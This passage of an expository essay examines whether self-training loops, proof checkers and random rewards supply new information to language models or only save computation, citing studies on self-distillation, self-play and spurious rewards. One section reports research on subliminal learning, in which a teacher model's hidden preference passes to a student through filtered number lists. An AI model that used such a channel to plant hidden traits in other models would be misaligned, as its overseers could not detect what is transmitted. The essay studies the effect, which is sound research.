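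In a separate experiment, the team prompted Pythia 6.9B, whose training data are public, with the openings of documents from those data. Before self-training, the model reproduced the original continuation word for word in about 540 cases from emails, web pages and Wikipedia. Afterwards it did so in about 34. Over the same period, its score on a set of science questions rose by about 2.5 percentage points. Both the loss of information about the documents' exact wording and the higher score are consistent with the inequality.

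### Self-Verified Distillation

A model can also check its own answers before training on them. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave Qwen3 models questions in mathematics, science and programming, without the answers. The model wrote several solutions to each question, then used different prompts to judge whether each solution led back to the original question, whether its facts and logic were sound, and whether its answer was correct. It repeated each check up to five times, and a solution had to pass every time.

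With eight solutions per question and five repetitions, Qwen3 4B improved by 10.0 percentage points on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and by 6.7 on HMMT, another mathematics competition. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points is the sum of the two. Summed the same way, the gains were 11.1 points for science and 8.3 for programming. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had smaller and less consistent gains, as one would expect if a weak model is also a weak judge.

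Stricter checking helped only if there were enough solutions to choose from. With few solutions per question, repeated checks rejected so many that little was left to train on.

Training the model on its own unchecked programs made it worse at programming. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, but the two teams used different models, training methods and sampling settings. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues got their best results in one set of experiments at a temperature of 2, sampling from only the ten most probable tokens. If the gain comes from changing the distribution in the right way, unchecked text could help with some settings and hurt with others. Nobody has yet tested this by running both methods on the same model.

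Lee and Liang also used tests with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep. Like the choice of settings, this added a few bits of information from outside the loop.

### Subliminal learning

Experiments on subliminal learning also suggest that what a model learns from a text depends on how closely the model is related to the text's generator. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any mention of the animal and trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers. The second copy often said cats when asked for its favorite animal.

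A person reading the numbers would learn nothing about cats. But the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, which differs only in having been given the instruction. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and learning to predict those numbers makes the student behave as if it had been given the instruction too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the instruction acts much like a fixed shift in the values the teacher computes internally, and training gives the student a similar shift. Most of the effect disappears when training leaves out the small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have made different predictions.

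In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much subliminal learning depends on how closely the teacher and student models are related. They trained many small student models on number lists from teachers with a favorite animal, and compared them with control students trained on lists from teachers without one.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that named the animal more readily than any control | Median increase in the animal's probability among those students |
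|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is therefore much stronger between closely related models, but it still occurs between unrelated ones. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must share the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights without adapters, which is hard to reconcile with the title claim of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

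Part of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues made new lists by drawing numbers at random, matching only those frequencies. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

How much a student picks up from such lists depends on how closely it is related to the teacher, which fits the finding that Qwen learned more from text generated by its own model family than from a stronger outside model's text. But subliminal learning can't directly explain why a model gains from its own unaltered text, because the generator then has no added instruction or preference for the student to pick up. Alemohammad and colleagues treat compatibility as a hypothesis because they did not measure how each text changed the student's weights.

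### Self-play without documents

In self-play, a model sets problems for itself and learns from trying to solve them. Self-play made programs superhuman at Go, but the rules of Go determine who has won, so Zenil and colleagues don't count it as a closed loop. A language model that writes its own questions about history or physics has no such rules to determine whether its answers are right.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much outside documents add to self-play. One copy of a model wrote questions and another answered them. The questioner earned the highest reward when the answerer was right half the time. In the full version, the questioner took each question and its answer from a document that the answerer couldn't see. The starting model, Qwen3 4B Base, averaged 35.8% on a range of reasoning tests. Self-play raised this to 40.7% without documents and 43.9% with them.

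So the model got about 60% of the improvement without any documents. Liu and colleagues argue that such gains soon run out, because the questioner and the solver have the same knowledge and errors in the invented answers build up. They cite R-Zero, which treats the solver's most common answer as correct. R-Zero's performance declined after three or four rounds, while the accuracy of those answers fell from 79% to 63%. This is probably because R-Zero rewards questions that the solver answers inconsistently, and the most common answer is least reliable on those questions.

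Other runs have lasted longer. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that interpret images, reports that accuracy was still rising in the fifth round without outside data. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model that locates things in satellite images improved from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds on a fixed set of questions and images, then levelled off. It kept improving when the researchers continued to add new ones, which suggests that the fixed set had run out of useful examples, but the new images also added outside information.

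### What a long-run experiment would need

Five or six rounds are too few to show whether improvement is levelling off for good. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for 200 rounds and fitted curves to the share of problems solved to estimate where each method would level off. They found that earlier methods stall because the model that sets the problems learns to make them needlessly complicated. Their own method got much further, but its loop was open because it used an outside judge, the proof checker Lean.

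A similar run could test a closed loop. The developer would fix the prompts, sampling settings and number of rounds beforehand, since choosing them by test score would let in outside information. One series of models would use the latest version of the model to judge its answers, and a second would always use the original version. If only the first series declined, the cause would be changes in the judge rather than self-training itself.

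The tests would need two kinds of question. New mathematics problems, whose answers nobody consults until the end, would measure skills that a model can improve by reasoning. Questions about invented telephone numbers that appear nowhere in the training data would reveal any leak of outside information.

The most useful comparison would be with the original model, given as much computing power per question as the whole loop used in training, so that it could make thousands of attempts at each problem and choose among them by its own judgment. If the self-trained models levelled off at or below the original's score, the loop would only have stored what the original could already work out, as the theory of sharpening predicts. If they passed that score and were still improving after several hundred rounds, sharpening the original model's preferences could not be the whole explanation.

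A model with a fixed number of weights must eventually stop improving. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the limit comes from the number of weights or from the quality of the model's judgment. If larger models with equally reliable judgment stopped at the same score, only a better judge could raise the limit.

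## Does a checker supply information or save computation?

Self-play with the proof checker Lean can go on for hundreds of rounds, and Li and colleagues would attribute this to outside information that Lean's verdicts supply. But a verdict follows from the statement, the proof and the rules of logic. Someone with all three and unlimited time could work it out, so by Shannon's measure the verdict gives them no information. People who emphasize computation therefore say that a checker only saves work. If they are right, a learner with enough computing power could do without the checker.

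### Measurements and proof checkers

Suppose a generator suggests places to dig a well, and a driller reports whether there is water at each one. Let W be the position of the water, K everything known beforehand, including the suggested place, and V the driller's verdict. If K doesn't settle whether there is water at that place, then

I(W;V|K) > 0

A proof checker's verdict is a function of the statement s, the proof p and the rules r, so

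H(V|s,p,r) = 0

For a reader who already has s, p and r, the verdict therefore adds no information about anything. Mao and colleagues make a similar point about mathematical problems with a single right answer. The question determines the answer, so even an answer key adds no mutual information for a reader who has the question.

The same search can involve either kind of verdict. A server that holds a 20-bit password gives a guessing program 20 bits over the whole search. The server could instead start by publishing a scrambled version of the password, using a function that is quick to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse. If only one password produces that scrambled version, the program can check each guess itself by scrambling it and comparing the result with the published version. It still needs about half a million guesses on average, but the server's replies now give it zero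 bits.

| Filter | What determines the verdict | Can it inform an ideal reader who has the text and the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling for water | The ground | Yes |
| A person's rating | That person's taste | Yes |
| Lean's verdict on a proof | The statement, the proof and the rules | No |
| The result of a game of Go | The moves and the rules | No |
| A program's tests | The program and the tests | Only if the reader lacks the tests |

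Some pipelines use both kinds of checker. Li and colleagues mention systems that rewrite low-level programs to run faster and keep the fastest versions that give correct output. The program and the tests determine whether the output is correct. The running time also depends on the machine, so timing a program supplies information to anyone without a full description of that machine.

### Testing the information-open account

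Li and colleagues call a pipeline information-open if I(X;S|D) is greater than zero, where X is whatever the task depends on, S the filter's record and D the data. For a proof checker, this term cannot exceed the length of the checker's own program, C. The data, the seed and C together determine every candidate proof and every verdict, and the seed has no connection with X, so

I(X;S|D) ≤ I(X;C|D) ≤ H(C|D)

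A one-megabyte checker program can supply at most about 8 million bits of information, whether it gives a thousand verdicts or a trillion. If the data already include the program, the checker supplies none. Lean's source code is public, so a model's training data may well include it. The driller has no such limit, because each new hole can reveal something the earlier ones did not.

The same argument applies to self-play at Go. The rules fit on a few pages and determine the winner of every finished game. By Shannon's measure, a program that plays itself millions of times gets no more information from the results than those pages contain. Everything else it learns about the game comes from computation.

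So mutual information doesn't explain why proof checkers and game rules help as much as they do. Li and colleagues' account works better for measurements, human ratings and tests that record what somebody wanted a program to do.

Their best reply is that a learner, unlike an ideal reader, has limited computation. A model may have the rules of logic in its weights and still be unable to tell whether a 50-page proof follows them. If it can do no better than even odds, the checker's verdict gives it one bit of V-information. Mao and colleagues likewise describe training as making information that a model already has easier to use.

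This reply is convincing, but it weakens Li and colleagues' other claim, that closed loops cannot improve. They argue for that claim with the data-processing inequality, which does not hold for V-information. A model that writes out where Ada's child was born and then trains on the sentence also gains usable information, without a checker. On this measure, a checker is one of several useful ways to apply computation.

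### The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

A proof that an AI system found in late 2026 shows what a checked text can give its readers. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) describes how it settled a question about quantum computers that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had raised more than 15 years earlier.

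A quantum computer can spread a single look at its input over many positions. If the input has a hidden repeating pattern, the computer may need exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one. Aaronson and Ambainis asked whether the advantage could be as large for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which almost never have such a pattern.

They turned this into a question about polynomials. After T looks, the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the input, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI gives this example with four bits:

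f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01, and x₁ and x₂ each have an influence of 0.02. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence. The conjectured minimum for that influence depends only on the degree and on how much the polynomial varies, not on the number of bits.

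An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one by repeatedly finding and reading an influential bit among those it hasn't read, until the polynomial hardly varies. For most inputs, the number of bits it must read grows only as a fixed power of T.

PSI's research system used a non-public Anthropic model. It had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The proof builds on published ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others.

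### What was new to its readers

An ideal reader who knew the definitions would have learned nothing from the theorem, because it follows from them and so had zero entropy both before and after the run. The system also observed nothing about the world beyond its inputs. Any information in Shannon's sense was about choices, such as which of many possible proofs the system wrote.

For actual readers, the truth of the statement was only a small part of the news. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that most researchers had expected no such speedup. Someone who was already 90% sure gains about 0.15 bits on learning that the conjecture is true. The proof is much more useful to mathematicians because it shows them an argument that years of work had not produced. Four researchers who studied it wrote that it combines several lines of earlier work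 "in a rather magical way".

Aaronson believed the proof before he understood it, because Lean had accepted it and experts had gone through it. He could learn from Lean's verdict that the theorem was true, but not how to apply the proof's method to another problem. The four researchers wrote a shorter exposition for that purpose. For someone who has the full proof, the exposition adds no mutual information but can add a great deal of usable information.

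An earlier attempt shows how much work the verdict saves. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof of the same conjecture, which Aaronson celebrated in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. They withdrew it after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. An ideal reader would have seen the flaw at once, but other readers had to either trust the paper or spend a long time checking it.

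Machine proofs can make that choice much harder. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. According to his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the November proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take 201 days to read at one line per second without stopping.

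### Filters that are partly wrong

Lean applies the right rules, but many filters rely on estimates of their own. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* models such a filter in linear regression. The true coefficients are θ*, and the filter accepts a generated example (x, y) if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here θ_c is the filter's own estimate, r sets how strict the filter is, and σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the filter's bias. Each round trains a new model on the examples that pass.

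In the short term, filtering can reduce the error because the reduction in variance outweighs the bias it adds. In the long run, the model converges on θ_c, whatever the true coefficients are. A stricter filter changes the speed of convergence but not the end point.

A single number is enough to show both effects. Suppose the true value is 10, the generator's first estimate is 7, and the filter's own estimate is 11. The generator adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the filter accepts anything from 7 to 15. With unlimited samples, the average accepted value becomes the next estimate:

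| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Limit | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The model is most accurate in round 4 and then gets worse, although it still ends up closer to the truth than it started. A filter that accepts only values from 9 to 13 brings the estimate to about 10.0 in one round, but the limit is still 11.

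This filter supplies information in Shannon's sense, because the generator's data do not determine θ_c. Its yes-or-no verdicts gradually pass on this estimate and its error. The paper also reports that a model trained on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then retrained for 40 rounds on its own filtered images, produced digits that looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 images. Without the filter, the images deteriorated badly.

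### When a perfect filter is too strict

Even a filter that knows the exact answer can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, again use linear regression, but their filter knows the true coefficients. It accepts an answer if it lies within a distance δ of the correct value. The generator has d coefficients, estimated from n real examples, and adds random noise of size τ to its answers. The share it accepts is roughly

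min(1, δ/√(τ² + d/n))

Sheen and Zhou find that a moderate amount of noise can reduce the final error. With very little noise, answers stay close to the generator's own estimates, so the filter mostly accepts answers to questions the generator already gets nearly right, and training on these improves it little. With more noise, the generator also produces some acceptable answers to questions it usually gets wrong. With too much noise, few answers pass and the new estimates become unreliable.

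A stricter filter helps when training can adjust every coefficient and enough answers still pass. If δ is small compared with the noise, the part of the error inherited from the original generator shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/τ)⁴. Halving δ therefore divides this part by about 16 but also halves the number of accepted answers.

The result can differ when training adjusts only some coefficients and leaves the rest fixed. Errors in the fixed coefficients then act as extra noise. A stricter filter doesn't remove this noise, and it accepts fewer answers to average it out. As the filter gets stricter, the model's error can therefore first fall and then rise. The filter uses the same true values at every level of strictness, so the amount of information it has doesn't determine how much the model improves.

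### Rewards chosen at random

Experiments with random rewards vary how much information the filter supplies while keeping the training method the same. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Rewards unrelated to correctness often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

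Shao and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, the model wrote Python-like code, without running it, in 65% of its solutions, and these solutions were right more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share to over 90%.

They suggest that clipping, a part of the training method, can strengthen such habits. Clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a set proportion, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never holds it back. Random updates would therefore tend to favor tokens that were already very probable.

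Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the score often improved when they turned clipping off. They also got gains with a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model.

Their own explanation is that strong models produce few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. They calculate that if c of G answers are right, the average loss from random rewards, compared with correct ones, is c(G − c)/G. For 16 answers, this is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are, but it is also 1.75 if only 2 are right. The loss always equals the whole push that correct rewards would have given towards right answers, so random rewards give no push on average. The formula may help explain why strong models are more stable, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

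### The dispute over memorized questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. Random rewards might therefore have made Qwen better at retrieving answers it had memorized.

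To test this, Wu and colleagues had a program generate new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily on these problems. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse.

The apparent gain also depends on the starting score. Qwen scored much higher on MATH-500 without the standard chat format, and Wu and colleagues found that much of its apparent gain only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies.

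Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. One of their OLMo-2 copies came from early in mid-training, the stage after pretraining, which uses more carefully chosen text. Its accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%, mainly because four of its eight runs reached 59% or more. But across 12 copies from mid-training, average changes ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

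The table compares the average gain from correct and random rewards, in percentage points. The two OLMo-2 copies come from before mid-training.

| Model | Test | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 after 34 billion tokens | New arithmetic problems | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-2 after 3,896 billion tokens | New arithmetic problems | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 29.1 | 21.4 |

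Knowing which answers were right accounted for nearly all of one model's gain but only about a quarter of another's. Random rewards can improve a model only by strengthening something it can already do.

Another experiment by Mao and colleagues supports this. They replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In its best run, one copy's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. The training contained no questions to solve and no correct rewards, so it could not have taught the model any answers and must have made the model's existing skills easier to use.

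*Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the explanations based on clipping, memorization and model strength, but leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Success in many attempts

If a checker mainly saves computation, a model trained with one should solve problems that the original model could also solve with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

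In a comparison on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their original versions with one attempt, but the originals did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

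An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose training makes a right answer to problem A more probable and a right answer to problem B less probable:

| Model | Chance of solving A in one attempt | Chance of solving B in one attempt | Average with one attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 86% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

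Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read one original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems it rarely got right, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Training on text from a stronger teacher model did extend what a student model could solve, which fits the view that a teacher's weights can be a source of new information.

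Pass@k relies on a checker, because something has to pick the right answer out of the k attempts. The original model can match the trained one only if a checker is available at the time of use. Training with a checker therefore does some of the searching and checking in advance, as the computation view predicts.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On their new arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the best the original model got in 16 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not pass that mark. But Yue and colleagues sometimes allowed 128 or 1,024 attempts, and the original Qwen might have caught up if given more than 16.

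Training also doesn't inevitably make a model lose the ability to solve some problems. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a model on its own unchecked programs, which greatly increased the share of hard problems it solved in five attempts.

The word "could" needs a limit on computation because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would produce any solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Training that reduces the number needed from a billion attempts to one makes a practically impossible task easy, even though the original model gave the solution a nonzero probability. Yue and colleagues' evidence covers the training methods of early 2025 and models with up to 32 billion parameters, and they suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might achieve more.

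### Separating the two contributions

Comparing a model given correct verdicts with one given random verdicts and the same amount of computation shows how much the correct verdicts contribute. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine control. But this comparison alone can't separate information from saved computation. In arithmetic, even a correct verdict adds no mutual information for a reader who has the question.

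A better experiment would use two tasks. One would be multiplying long numbers, where the question determines the answer. The other would be recalling two-digit locker numbers that the researchers had assigned at random to invented people, where it doesn't. Copies of the same model would train on each task in three ways:

- with correct verdicts on their answers
- with the same verdicts shuffled among the answers to each question, so that the number of passes stays the same but doesn't show which answers are right
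- with no outside verdicts, but with extra computation for checking their own answers

Shuffled verdicts are a fairer control than coin tosses, which would reward about half of all answers even when the model is right only 2% of the time.

| Training | Multiplication | Locker numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | Large improvement | Rises towards 100% |
| Shuffled verdicts | Improvement only from strengthening existing skills | Stays near 1% |
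| More computation for self-checking | Approaches the result with correct verdicts | Stays near 1% |

These are predictions, and the entry for self-checked multiplication is the least certain. It assumes that the model has learned the rules of arithmetic and can apply them reliably given enough time. If so, the extra computation the model needs to match the copy with correct verdicts would measure how much computation the checker saves.

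For the locker numbers, the correct verdicts can supply up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per person, and a copy without the verdicts has no other source for those bits.
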